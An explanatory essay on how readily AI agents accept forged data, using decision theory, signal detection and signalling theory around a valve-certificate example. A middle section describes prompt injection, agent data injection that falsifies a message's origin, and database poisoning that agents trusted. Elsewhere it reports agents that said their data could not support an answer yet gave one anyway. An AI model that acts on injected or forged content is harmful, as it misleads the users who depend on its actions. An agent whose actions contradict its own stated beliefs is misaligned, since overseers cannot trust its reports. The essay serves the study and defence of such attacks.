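# Do AI agents trust forged data in steps or by degrees, and how can their skepticism be made proportionate?

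## What a step-like response to forged data is

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions, such as searching the web, buying goods or writing records, rather than only answering questions. Agents act on what they read, such as documents, database entries and the output of other software, any of which someone may have fabricated. Researchers have begun to measure how readily agents accept fabricated material, and whether acceptance rises gradually or all at once as the fabrications get better.

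Suppose an agent that buys valves for a factory receives an offer from a new supplier, along with a safety certificate that appears to come from a testing laboratory. The certificate is fake, and the supplier could have made it at any of four levels of quality. A crude version misspells the laboratory's name. A passable version has clean text but cites a safety standard that lapsed years ago. A competent version has the right standard, layout and serial number format, and its only flaw is a slightly wrong stamp. A flawless version matches a genuine certificate in every detail the agent can see. All four are forged data, meaning data that someone has made up or altered to pass as genuine.

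*SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud*, a February 2026 press release from Britain's Serious Fraud Office, describes a real fraud of this kind. The director of a parts trader doctored genuine airworthiness certificates on a home computer and invented managers to sign the paperwork. The firm sold over 60,000 aircraft engine parts with forged certificates between January 2019 and July 2023. The sales stopped when an airline asked the manufacturer Safran whether a part was authentic, and Safran recognized the certificate as a fake. The airline's inquiry was a check, meaning a step that takes resources and gives independent evidence on whether data is genuine.

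If we run the valve purchase many times at each level of quality, we can measure how often the agent accepts the certificate. The agent's acceptance curve plots this rate against the strength or quality of the evidence. The two curves below are invented examples.

| Quality of the forgery | Step-like agent accepts | Graded agent accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Crude | 2% | 10% |
| Passable | 3% | 35% |
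| Competent | 95% | 60% |
| Flawless | 97% | 90% |

As forgeries improve, a step-like response stays nearly flat, jumps over a narrow range, and is nearly flat again, while a graded response rises over the whole range. Averaged over the four levels, both agents accept about 49 percent of the fakes, so a test that reports only the average would not show the difference. A forger who turns a crude fake into a passable one barely raises the step-like agent's acceptance rate, and the next improvement produces nearly all of the increase. With the graded agent, every improvement raises the rate somewhat.

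The shape of such a curve depends partly on how the tester chose the levels. "Passable" and "competent" have no unit, and the distance between them may be far larger than the distance between "crude" and "passable", in which case a jump reflects the spacing of the levels. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, avoided this problem for a different decision, whether a tool is worth using, by computing a numerical evidence score for every question from a fixed rule. Pooling results from several agents can also make steps look gradual. If four agents each jump from 0 to 100 percent, but at four different levels, their average climbs steadily through 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent. The average over twelve models in Aggarwal (2026), *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, doesn't show that four of them never committed to an answer and three committed regardless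 of the evidence.

### Belief, choice, checking and commitment

"The agent accepts the certificate" combines four things, each of which can change suddenly or gradually. The first is the agent's belief, meaning the probability it assigns to the certificate being genuine. The second is its choice to accept or reject the certificate. The third is how much effort it puts into checking, from doing nothing, to searching the laboratory's register, to testing a sample valve. The fourth is how much it commits, such as whether it orders five valves or five thousand, and whether it pays on delivery or in advance.

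Smoothing a belief means making it follow the evidence, so that a slightly better certificate raises the probability slightly. The only way to smooth a single yes-or-no decision, such as whether to place an order, is to randomize it, say by approving six in ten doubtful certificates by lot. Few buyers would want that, and decision theory gives conditions under which a sharp cut-off is the best rule. A gradual acceptance curve also doesn't prove that an agent is careful. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that maximizes expected utility switches actions at a threshold, whereas one that chooses with some randomness shifts gradually. The slope in the right-hand column of the table could therefore come from noise in the agent's choices.

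Checking and commitment leave more room for gradual responses. An agent can look up a serial number when it has a small doubt and telephone the laboratory when it has a larger one. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) treats verifying as a separate option beside acting and abstaining. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on the resources it takes, its reliability, and the loss from acting on a false premise. Commitment is even simpler to adjust by degrees, since the agent can approve the supplier but order only fifty valves at first. An agent has effort-sensitive skepticism if its doubt and its checking vary with the stakes and with how much effort it would take to fake the evidence. Such an agent may still use a sharp rule for the final yes or no.

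A tester cannot infer one of the four from another. In Aggarwal's experiment, the models' stated probabilities barely moved while the share of runs in which they committed to an answer changed by 48 points. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes agents that reported that their data could not support an answer but mostly gave one anyway, and *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a model that correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose it. The gap between stated beliefs and decisions may be narrowing, since Yamin and colleagues found only small discrepancies in the strongest models they tested.

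### Log-odds, base rates and calibration

Whether a belief changes smoothly depends on the scale used to measure it. The base rate is the share of incoming data that is forged. If 5 percent of certificates are forged, the agent should give a certificate it hasn't yet examined a 95 percent probability of being genuine, which is odds of 19 to 1. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which here is ln 19, or about 2.94. Log-odds are useful because the effects of independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale.

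Suppose a misaligned stamp appears on 40 percent of forged certificates and 2 percent of genuine ones. It is 20 times as common among fakes, so finding it subtracts ln 20, or 3.00, from the log-odds that a certificate is genuine. An agent that was 95 percent confident the certificate was genuine should now be 49 percent confident. A different flaw of the same strength subtracts another 3.00 and lowers the agent's confidence to 4.5 percent, and a third lowers it to 0.2 percent. The three flaws are equally strong evidence, but the probability drops by 46 points, then 44, then 4. An agent that updates perfectly will therefore show something like a step on a percentage scale, especially if the tester uses only a few levels of forgery quality. The sign of an error is a jump in log-odds larger than the evidence warrants.

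That calculation depends heavily on the evidence being independent. If the supplier adds an inspection report and an email from the laboratory, the same person may have written all three documents. An agent that counts them as separate evidence will become confident far too quickly.

An agent is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. For example, 80 percent of the certificates it rates 80 percent likely to be genuine should be genuine. But if 5 percent of the certificates in a market are fake, an agent that answers "95 percent" for every certificate is perfectly calibrated, even though it cannot tell a genuine certificate from a forged one. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, raises this objection to the standard calibration measures in general and proposes an older method that measures calibration separately from the ability to tell true cases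 from false ones.

### Sensitivity and criterion

The method is signal detection theory, which comes from research on human perception. It assumes that each certificate gives the agent some amount of evidence that it is genuine. Genuine certificates tend to give more evidence than forged ones, but the amounts for each kind follow a bell curve, and the two curves overlap. The agent accepts any certificate whose evidence is above some threshold. Wherever the threshold is, the agent can accept forged data (false acceptance) or reject genuine data (false rejection).

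Let H, the hit rate, be the share of genuine certificates that the agent accepts, and let FA, the false-alarm rate, be the share of forged certificates that it accepts. The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. Then, assuming that the two bell curves are equally wide,

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA))/2

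Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the bell curves in units of their spread. It measures how well the agent tells genuine data from forged, wherever it draws the line. The criterion, c, is the position of that line relative to the midpoint between the curves. The agent is strict if c is positive and lenient if c is negative. These signs are reversed in some studies, which count catching a fake as the hit. *Represented but misread* (2026) does this by treating AI-written texts as the signal to detect.

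Two hypothetical agents each check 100 genuine and 100 forged certificates. The lenient agent accepts 90 genuine and 30 forged certificates, so its d' is about 1.8 and its c is −0.38. The strict agent accepts 70 genuine and 10 forged, so it has the same d' but a c of +0.38. Each makes 40 errors. A stricter instruction might make the lenient agent behave like the strict one. It would then accept 20 fewer forged certificates and reject 20 more genuine ones, but it would be no better at telling them apart. An agent that accepted 90 genuine and 10 forged certificates would be better at this, with a d' of about 2.6.

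The number of each kind of error depends on the base rate. Among 1,000 certificates of which 50 are fakes, the lenient agent accepts 15 fakes and rejects 95 genuine certificates, while the strict one accepts 5 fakes and rejects 285 genuine certificates. In the theory, a change in payoffs or in the expected base rate should change c but not d'. *Represented but misread* tests this by telling models that 20, 50 or 80 percent of the texts they are shown came from an AI.

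To apply these measures to the two acceptance curves in the table, suppose each agent accepts genuine certificates as often as flawless forgeries, which is 97 percent of the time for the step-like agent and 90 percent for the graded one. As forgeries improve from crude to flawless, d' falls from 3.9 to 3.8, 0.2 and then 0 for the step-like agent, and from 2.6 to 1.7, 1.0 and then 0 for the graded one. The step-like agent is much better at detecting forgeries until its ability collapses at the third level. Its c falls from +0.09 to −1.88, which can happen even if its line never moves, because better forgeries shift the midpoint from which c is measured. For a related reason, Dong and colleagues object to comparing criteria across benchmarks with different mixes of examples.

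### Forged content and injected instructions

Most work on attacks against agents concerns prompt injection rather than forged data. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines prompt injection as instructions placed in outside content to make a model do something the user did not ask for. A hidden instruction in the certificate file to approve the supplier would be prompt injection, while a false pressure rating is forged data.

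*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) distinguishes commands from false claims using two example messages from a website selling airline tickets for £100. One tells the agent to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper, and the other promises to refund 90 percent of the price after three days. The refund offer contains no command and does harm only if it is a lie. An agent that accepts it is still doing its job of finding a cheap ticket.

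Defenses that look for instructions therefore miss forged data that contains none. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that plants its own instruction and raises an alarm when incoming text diverts the model from it. A false pressure rating doesn't divert the model, so the detector raises no alarm. Another common defense marks outside material so that the model can keep it separate from its instructions. The agent is supposed to use a certificate as data, though, and marking it correctly doesn't make its contents true. The wording doesn't help either, since "tested to 40 bar" reads the same whether or not anyone tested the valve. Schlichtkrull concludes that agents need corroboration from elsewhere and some assessment of the source. OpenAI similarly acknowledges that catching well-developed attacks with input filters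 becomes as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context.

One borderline case is material from an outsider that an agent mistakes for trusted information, such as the name of a message's sender. In the valve example, the agent might take the supplier's own text for a reply from the laboratory's register. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, class this as a form of prompt injection, and most of the existing defenses they tested failed to stop it reliably. It still fits the definition of forged data, because it carries no command and falsifies the data's origin.

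### The step as a hypothesis

*Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) contains the clearest statement of the hypothesis that agents accept forged data in steps. The researchers planted false entries in a database about software and reported break points at which trust flipped from 0 to 100 percent. But when the agents fetched the data through a real tool, acceptance at one level of forgery took intermediate values of 15 to 32 percent, which is a reason to doubt the hypothesis.

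The most direct evidence on this question comes from experiments that vary the amount or polish of the data an agent sees, or the source and its stated reliability, and hold the rest fixed. Signal detection measurements can show whether acceptance jumps because the agent can't tell forged data from real data or because its threshold for accepting data has shifted. Tests of agents that search, buy and work together show what happens when an agent can look elsewhere before it acts. Trials of remedies show whether each one changes an agent's beliefs, choices, checking or commitments. Decision theory, signaling theory and the economics of counterfeit money predict where jumps should appear and how forgers would exploit them.

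Four levels of quality are too few to show whether the response is a step. If acceptance goes from 3 percent to 95 percent between neighboring levels, the rise between them could be sudden or gradual. The flat parts of the curve are also uncertain, because an agent that accepts none of 20 forgeries may have a true acceptance rate as high as 17 percent. A good test would use many closely spaced levels of evidence, many trials at each, and a separate curve for every agent. If those curves climb steadily, the step hypothesis is wrong.

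## Decision theory: when a sharp threshold is the right response

Suppose the agent buying valves knows how likely each certificate is to be forged and can only accept or reject it. If the agent minimizes its average loss, it will switch from accepting to rejecting at a sharp threshold, however gradually its belief changes.

### The two losses set the line

Say that rejecting a genuine certificate costs the factory $500, because it must buy from a dearer supplier, and that accepting a forged one costs $10,000 in failed valves. Correct decisions cost nothing. If q is the probability that the certificate is forged, accepting has an expected loss of 10,000q and rejecting has an expected loss of 500(1 − q). The agent should therefore accept when

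q/(1 − q) < 500/10,000

The agent should accept a certificate only if the odds of forgery are below the loss from a false rejection divided by the loss from a false acceptance. Here the limit is odds of 1 to 20, or a 4.8 percent chance of forgery, so the agent should accept every certificate at 4.7 percent and reject every one at 4.9 percent.

Randomizing would make things worse. At a 2 percent chance of forgery, accepting loses $200 on average and rejecting loses $490. An agent that accepts six in ten such certificates at random loses $316 on average. The average loss from randomizing always falls between the losses from always accepting and always rejecting, so randomizing can't beat the better of the two, at least while the forger doesn't adapt to the rule.

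Physicians have used this rule for decades. *The threshold model revisited* describes the original version, in which a doctor treats a patient if the probability of disease is above the point where treating and not treating have the same expected utility. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, proved a similar result for an agent that either acts on its own prediction or hands the decision to a human. If the agent is calibrated, exactly one threshold minimizes the expected loss. When an error is four times as bad as using the human's time, the agent should act only if it is at least 75 percent sure. A constant bias in the agent's probabilities moves the effective threshold by the same amount, and a larger bias increases the expected loss.

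A jump in acceptance therefore doesn't prove bad judgment. The quality of an agent's judgment depends on where the jump occurs and whether it moves when the losses change. If a bad valve could cost $100,000, the threshold should fall from 4.8 to 0.5 percent. An agent that keeps accepting the same certificates is ignoring the larger loss.

An error in the agent's estimate of the chance of forgery matters only if it moves the estimate across the threshold. An agent that puts the chance at 20 percent when it is really 60 percent rejects the certificate either way. Even an error that changes the decision costs little if the true probability is close to the threshold. In a market where 5 percent of certificates are fake, accepting one at random loses $500 on average and rejecting it loses $475, so the wrong choice costs only $25 more. Rough probabilities may therefore be good enough, provided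 that the agent applies the losses correctly. Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Bellman Language Models*, found this in a simulated coding task with known probabilities, where a language model estimated the probabilities and a standard solver chose the actions. The solver did as well with the model's estimates as with the true values, but the model did worse when it chose the actions itself.

Small models often misapply the losses. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, gave six of them the same evidence with different penalties for each kind of error. In one case, the penalty was 100 for giving a student unneeded support and 1,000 for missing a dropout, so the model should have intervened above a 9.1 percent risk. When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability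 stated in the same response. Adding the penalties also shifted their probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points, more than sampling noise would explain, although the evidence hadn't changed. Three of the larger models contradicted themselves only 5 to 8 percent of the time when they reasoned step by step.

### Adding a check

Now suppose the agent can telephone the laboratory for $20 and always learn the truth. It then makes the right decision and loses only the $20, whatever the chance of forgery, q. Accepting without a call is better only if 10,000q is less than 20, which means q is below 0.2 percent. Rejecting without a call is better only if 500(1 − q) is less than 20, which means q is above 96 percent. The agent should call when q is between those two values.

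This removes most of the jump. Without the call, the share of certificates that the agent accepts drops from 100 percent to zero at the 4.8 percent line. With the call, the share drops only from 100 to 99.8 percent at the 0.2 percent line, because the agent still accepts the genuine certificates. It then falls steadily as forgeries become more likely, reaches 4 percent at the upper line, and drops to zero there. *CATWAY* (2026) proves the general point for robots that can execute a command, ask about it or refuse it. When asking is the best option over some range of probabilities, the robot never faces a direct choice between executing and refusing.

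The agent still switches abruptly from never calling to always calling at 0.2 percent. A tester who presents only forgeries will also see acceptance jump from 0 to 100 percent at that threshold, because the call exposes every forgery until one is good enough that the agent doesn't call. The call hasn't smoothed the response to forgeries, but it has made them much harder to pass off, because the forger now needs evidence about 25 times as strong, measured in odds.

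Most real checks make mistakes. The person at the laboratory may misread the serial number, or the register may be out of date. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* credits two physicians, Pauker and Kassirer, with showing that an imperfect test splits the single treatment threshold into two, with testing worthwhile between them. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives formulas for both. In the valve example, let s be the share of forgeries that the call catches and t the share of genuine certificates that it passes. The agent should call when q is between

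(20 + 500(1 − t)) / (500(1 − t) + 10,000s)

and

(500t − 20) / (500t + 10,000(1 − s))

When s and t are both 1, these are the 0.2 and 96 percent found above. If both are 0.9, they become 0.8 and 30 percent.

| | No check | Perfect check | Check with 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept unchecked below | 4.8% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Reject unchecked above | 4.8% | 96% | 30% |
| Drop in acceptance at the lower line | 100% to 0% | 100% to 99.8% | 100% to 89% |
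| Drop in acceptance at the upper line | same line | 4% to 0% | 66% to 0% |

An unreliable check thus restores much of the jump. The upper line falls so far because a call that misses one forgery in ten can't make a very doubtful certificate safe enough to accept. If the chance of forgery is 40 percent before the call, it is still 7 percent after the laboratory confirms the certificate, which is above the 4.8 percent line. The agent would therefore reject the certificate whatever the laboratory replied, and the call would waste $20.

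*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* builds its method on the principle that a check has value only if its result could change the action. An agent that instead rated a check by how much it lowers the expected loss of the action already planned would never check anything, because that loss, averaged over the possible results, is the same as before the check. Evaluating checks one at a time can also mislead, because two checks together may change a decision that neither could change alone.

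Higher stakes don't always justify more checking. Suppose a certificate has a 5 percent chance of being forged, and the error rate is still 10 percent and the loss from a false rejection still $500. The agent should accept without calling if a bad valve would cost less than $1,500, call if it would cost between $1,500 and $81,500, and reject without calling above that. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* proves that any imperfect check has such an upper limit. A perfect check has no limit, as long as it costs less than the expected loss from rejecting.

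Medical testing shows the same pattern. *DECIDE-Lab*, a framework for choosing laboratory tests, gives an example on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One blood marker could change the treatment decision when the prior probability of sepsis was between about 13 and 65 percent, while an illustrative lactate result could do so only between 23 and 45 percent. A heavier penalty for missing sepsis can make immediate treatment better than further testing, because waiting is harmful.

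The size of an order can also vary smoothly, but only if the expected profit or loss from each extra valve depends on how many the agent orders. If every valve adds the same expected profit or loss, the agent should order as many as it can or none. But if the damage from bad valves grows with the square of the number installed, because failures compound, the best order is proportional to the odds that the certificate is genuine. An agent that should order 95 valves at a 5 percent chance of forgery should then order 45 at 10 percent, 20 at 20 percent and 5 at 50 percent.

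### Why belief itself can look sudden

So far the belief could change as smoothly as we liked, and only the action jumped. But as the example of the three equally strong flaws showed, a perfectly updated belief can look sudden too. If x is the log-odds that a certificate is genuine, the probability is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

As x rises, p follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat close to 0 and 100 percent and steepest at 50 percent. Moving from 10 to 90 percent always takes 4.4 units of log-odds. If each detail on a certificate is worth 0.2 units, because it is about 1.2 times as common on genuine certificates as on forged ones, the rise takes 22 details and looks gradual. If each is worth 3.0 units, like the misaligned stamp, the rise takes two details and looks like a step.

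Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested whether language models follow such a curve. In-context learning means that a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt, without retraining. The researchers showed Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 example answers that fit a personality, such as a narcissist's, and measured the probability that its next answer would fit too. They combined this with activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations to push it toward or away from the personality. They modeled the log-odds of a matching answer as

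b + a·m + γN^(1 − α)

where b is the starting log-odds, m is the strength of the steering, and N is the number of examples. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. Steering thus acts like a change in the model's prior belief, and examples act like evidence. Since the exponent is below 1, evidence accumulates sub-linearly, with each example adding less than the one before.

An example with invented values, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, shows how this produces a sudden change. Without steering, the probability of a matching answer is 2 percent after 4 examples, 12 percent after 16, 50 percent after 36, 88 percent after 64 and 98 percent after 100. Steering worth two units of log-odds would move the halfway point from 36 examples to 16. It would therefore raise the probability at 16 examples from 12 to 50 percent, but would barely change it at 100 examples.

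The model's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the observed probabilities across five personalities. It also predicted the number of examples needed to reach the halfway point, with a correlation of 0.97. The overall fit was about as good for Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the larger Llama-3.1-70B, which needed far fewer examples. In a task where models had to learn swapped labels for the mood of financial news, the correlation was 0.96.

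Very strong steering pushed answers toward chance instead of further along the curve, and steering had no clear effect on some models. The theory covers only a choice between one concept and its opposite. More importantly for forged data, the models were imitating a pattern, not judging whether a document is genuine. If evidence from documents accumulated in the same way, a hundred forgeries by one author would count as much as ten independent documents under the invented values above, when they should count for little more than one.

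Bigelow and colleagues also fitted their model to averages over many random sets of examples, so their smooth curves don't show how suddenly the language model changed its answers within any one set.

### How averages and noise hide jumps

A large group of sharp agents can look gradual on average, as the four agents did, and so can a single noisy one. Suppose a thousand agents all calculate the chance of forgery correctly but work for factories with different losses. Each has a sharp threshold, and the thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale. The table compares their average with a single sharp agent, and with a single agent whose threshold is always 3.0 but whose reading of the evidence varies from run to run with the same standard deviation.

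| Log-odds that the certificate is genuine | Probability | One sharp agent accepts | Average of 1,000 sharp agents | One noisy agent accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 73% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| 2.0 | 88% | 0% | 16% | 16% |
| 2.5 | 92% | 0% | 31% | 31% |
| 3.5 | 97% | 100% | 69% | 69% |
| 4.0 | 98% | 100% | 84% | 84% |
| 5.0 | 99% | 100% | 98% | 98% |

The last two columns are identical, so the average alone can't show which kind of agent produced it. A tester can tell them apart by giving each agent the same certificate many times. Each sharp agent will give the same answer every time, while the noisy agent will sometimes accept and sometimes reject.

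*One Giant Leap for Categorizers* (Smith and Ell, 2015) shows that averaging can make sudden learning look gradual. Smith and Ell simulated 50 learners who each jumped from guessing to near-perfect accuracy, but at different times, and the average accuracy rose gradually. When they aligned the curves at each learner's jump, the average also jumped. They applied the same method to data from people learning to sort images by a simple rule and found a rise of about 40 percentage points between one block of six trials and the next. Aligning curves can itself exaggerate a jump, because it picks out the moment when performance happened to look good. Smith and Ell measured this bias by simulating 676 combinations of accuracy before and after the jump, and found almost none at the accuracies that people showed. A tester who aligns agents' acceptance curves would have to run a similar control.

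Language models differ enough for this to matter. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, and estimated the accuracy at which each would hand over half of its decisions to a human. The estimates ranged from 53 percent for GPT-5-mini to over 100 percent for two models, so those two would hand over most decisions even when certain to be right. If every model switched sharply at its own estimate, the share of models acting alone would be 25 percent at an accuracy of 60 percent, 50 percent at 88 and 75 percent at 95. The real models didn't switch sharply, and for some the share of decisions handed over rose and fell as accuracy increased, so noise added to the smoothing.

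How much noise there is seems to depend on the model's ability. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models up to 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney disease screening, the social deduction game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments. For each case they put 16 questions to the model and inferred a single underlying belief from the answers. They then modeled each yes-or-no choice as

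log-odds of choosing yes = β × (log-odds of the belief − threshold)

A large β gives nearly a step. With β = 1, the chance of a yes rises from 10 to 90 percent over 4.4 units of log-odds, and with β = 10 it does so over 0.44. The weaker models had noisy, shallow curves, and the stronger the model, the closer its curve came to a threshold. A more capable model may therefore show a sharper step simply because it applies its decision rule more consistently.

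Some of the noise comes from reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for probabilities after each attempt. About half of the variation in these probabilities came from which line of reasoning the model happened to produce. An agent could apply a sharp threshold in every run and still have a smooth acceptance curve across runs, because it reaches a different belief each time.

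### When a document contradicts what the model knows

An agent can also compare a document with what its model learned in training. Researchers call a disagreement between the two a knowledge conflict. Common methods use a fixed rule to decide which to believe, such as always following the document. Pham and Tran (2026) argue in *Don't Pick a Winner* that no fixed rule can work well everywhere, because the right answer depends on how often documents are reliable.

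Their argument scores a correct answer +1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0, so an agent should answer only if it is more than 50 percent sure. If a share π of the documents is right, an agent that always follows the document scores 2π − 1 on average. An agent that always uses its own knowledge, and is right 60 percent of the time, averages 0.2 whatever π is. Both scores are straight lines when plotted against π. The same is true of any fixed rule, because its average score is a weighted average of its scores on right and wrong documents, with weights π and 1 − π.

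An agent that knows π should use its own knowledge when π is below 0.6 and follow the document above that. Its score is flat at first and then rises, so it is convex (it bends upward), and it is never lower than the score of either fixed rule. If 30 percent of documents are right, always following them scores −0.4, while relying on memory scores 0.2. If 90 percent are right, relying on memory still scores 0.2, while following the documents scores 0.8. Pham and Tran prove that the best attainable score is convex in general, so a fixed rule falls short of it wherever the rule isn't exactly optimal.

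The prior can enter as a shift in log-odds. If a system learned to judge answers where a fraction π₀ of documents were right, and now works where the fraction is π, it should add

ln(π/(1 − π)) − ln(π₀/(1 − π₀))

to the log-odds of every answer that comes from a document. Moving from 25 to 75 percent multiplies the odds by 9, so an answer that looked 40 percent likely becomes 86 percent likely and the system should now give it. In the valve market, a rise in the share of forgeries from 5 to 20 percent should lower the log-odds of every certificate by 1.56. An agent that goes on accepting certificates with the same appearance is too trusting after the change, even if its rule was perfect before.

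The size of a disagreement can't replace the prior. The AdaCAD method gives a document more weight the more it changes the model's predictions. Pham and Tran measured this weight on documents containing a wrong answer. It averaged 0.375 when the model knew the right answer and 0.367 when it didn't, so it carried almost no information about which source to trust. When the model knew the answer and the document was wrong, the model answered wrongly 70 percent of the time with AdaCAD and 20 percent of the time when it read the document normally.

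The GRACE benchmark keeps a question fixed and changes only the facts supplied with it. Thirteen existing methods were tested on it, each scored as the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With the Qwen model, methods that followed the supplied facts, or left the choice to the model, scored 64 to 72 when the facts were right and −57 to −74 when they contained a planted wrong answer. Methods that relied on the model's memory avoided the large negative scores but scored much lower when the facts were right.

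The paper's own system has the model write notes from its internal knowledge, estimates how reliable each note is, and then answers or abstains using a prior that the user supplies. On GRACE overall, it scored 45.3 with Qwen and 35.0 with Llama, against 29.4 and 27.5 for the best existing method. When half of the documents were correct, it led by 21 points with Qwen and 4 with Llama. The lead disappeared when nearly all the documents were correct, as the theory predicts, because the best rule is then to follow them.

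In these comparisons, the researchers gave the system the true share of correct documents, which a real user would have to estimate, for example by auditing a sample. The results were also weaker on data unlike GRACE. On ClashEval, where 89 percent of documents contained altered facts, the system with Llama scored −29.1. It beat several methods that adjust how far the model trusts the document, but GenRead, which ignores the document, scored −9.5. The system was badly overconfident, giving an average probability of 49 percent to answers that were right 18 percent of the time. On questions about housing law, which the model mostly got wrong from memory, the system with Qwen scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for simply reading the document.

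The log-odds shift is exact only if correct documents look the same in every setting, incorrect documents do too, and only their proportions change. That assumption may be reasonable for accidental errors, but a forger who adapts to the rule breaks it, because the forgeries get better even if their share stays the same.

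## Signalling theory: how a forger responds to the acceptance rule

A sharp threshold is the best rule against a fixed mix of genuine and forged certificates. But a forger who knows the threshold can put just enough work into each fake to pass it. Economists and biologists study this problem in signalling theory, which describes when a receiver can believe a sender who would gain from lying.

### When a signal is informative

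Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed how education could reveal a worker's ability even if it taught nothing useful. In Spence's example, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2, and an employer can't tell them apart before hiring. A quantity y of education costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y\* of education and 1 to everyone else. Nobody gains from any amount except zero or exactly y\*, because the wage changes only there. The less productive workers stay at zero if 1 > 2 − y\*, and the more productive ones choose y\* if 2 − y\*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when

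1 < y\* < 2

If y\* is 0.8, everyone studies and the employer learns nothing. If it is 2.5, nobody studies. At intermediate values, only the more productive workers study, because education costs them less than the extra wage and costs the others more.

The same condition applies to certificates. Suppose acceptance is worth $1,000 to any supplier, and a unit of polish, such as a more accurate layout or stamp, costs a forger $10 and a genuine laboratory $2. A required standard between 100 and 500 units would then keep forgers out and let genuine suppliers in. If polish cost both the same, no standard would separate them.

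Separation can still be wasteful. If half of Spence's workers belong to each group and nobody can signal, the employer pays everyone 1.5. With y\* at 1.5, the more productive workers earn 2 but spend 0.75 on education, so even they are worse off than without the signal.

Biologists arrived at a similar theory, which Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, trace to Amotz Zahavi's 1975 proposal that elaborate male ornaments reduce survival and so demonstrate genetic quality to mates. Grafen, in *Biological signals as handicaps* (1990), expressed the idea mathematically and proved that stable signaling can arise this way. Many biologists concluded that honest signals have to handicap the signaler.

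Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, showed that this doesn't follow. In their simplest example, an animal can signal any quality up to its true one at no cost, but exaggerating is fatal, so every animal signals honestly. Honesty depends on the cost of a false signal, so a true one can be free. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, extended the result to a wide class of models, in which an honest signal can even benefit its sender directly. They also point out that honesty in Grafen's model comes from differences between senders in the cost of a stronger signal. An agent therefore has no reason to demand expensive paperwork from genuine suppliers if forgers already find cheap paperwork hard to copy.

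Lachmann and colleagues compare peacocks with sparrows to explain where the cost of lying can come from. A peahen can't verify a male's genes before mating, so the cost has to lie in growing the tail. A sparrow's dark throat patch advertises fighting ability and takes almost no resources to grow, but a rival can test it by starting a fight, and other birds attack those that exaggerate. A certificate can work like the throat patch if the agent can check it and a failed check hurts the forger.

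### How much a forger spends

Suppose again that acceptance is worth $1,000 to the forger and each unit of polish costs $10. If the agent accepts every certificate with at least 20 units and rejects the rest, the forger buys exactly 20 units for $200 and keeps $800. Stopping at 19 units would waste $190 on a rejected certificate, and a twenty-first unit would add $10 to the bill for no benefit.

Now suppose that the chance of acceptance starts at zero and rises by 0.01 with each unit. Another unit adds $10 to the forger's expected prize and costs $10, so extra effort gains nothing. More generally, let a(e) be the chance of acceptance at effort e, V the prize, and k the cost of one more unit. The forger's expected profit is

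V·a(e) − k·e

and one more unit changes it by V·a′(e) − k, where a′(e) is the slope of the acceptance curve. Extra effort never pays if, at every level of effort,

V·a′(e) ≤ k

The slope times the prize must not exceed the marginal cost of forgery. With a prize of $1,000, the steepest safe slope is 0.01 per unit, and with a prize of $10,000, it is 0.001. The agent should therefore respond more gradually to polish when the forger has more to gain.

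*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) states the rule for any two levels of quality: the gain in acceptance from moving between them must not exceed the cost of the move, measured as a share of the prize. Strategic classification means sorting people who can alter their own data. Braverman and Garg define efficiency as accuracy minus the effort qualified people spend altering their data, and prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, a rule that gives nobody a reason to alter their data achieves the highest possible efficiency.

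A sharp step can also deter forgers if it is high enough. At $10 a unit, reaching a step above 100 units costs more than the prize. Braverman and Garg give an example with scores from 1 to 100, where everyone at 50 or above is qualified and each extra point costs a third of the prize. A threshold at 50 would let in unqualified people who raise their scores. A threshold at 52 sorts everyone correctly, because a person at 49 would have to spend the whole prize to reach it. But qualified people at 50 and 51 must then spend two-thirds and one-third of the prize, respectively, to reach the threshold.

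A high step doesn't stop a forger who starts close to it. The director in the aircraft parts fraud altered genuine certificates, which already had most of the right details. A forger who starts at 90 units needs to spend only about $100 on improvements to pass a step at 100. The slope rule would remove the gain from those improvements, but it wouldn't help detect the altered certificate, which it would still accept 90 percent of the time.

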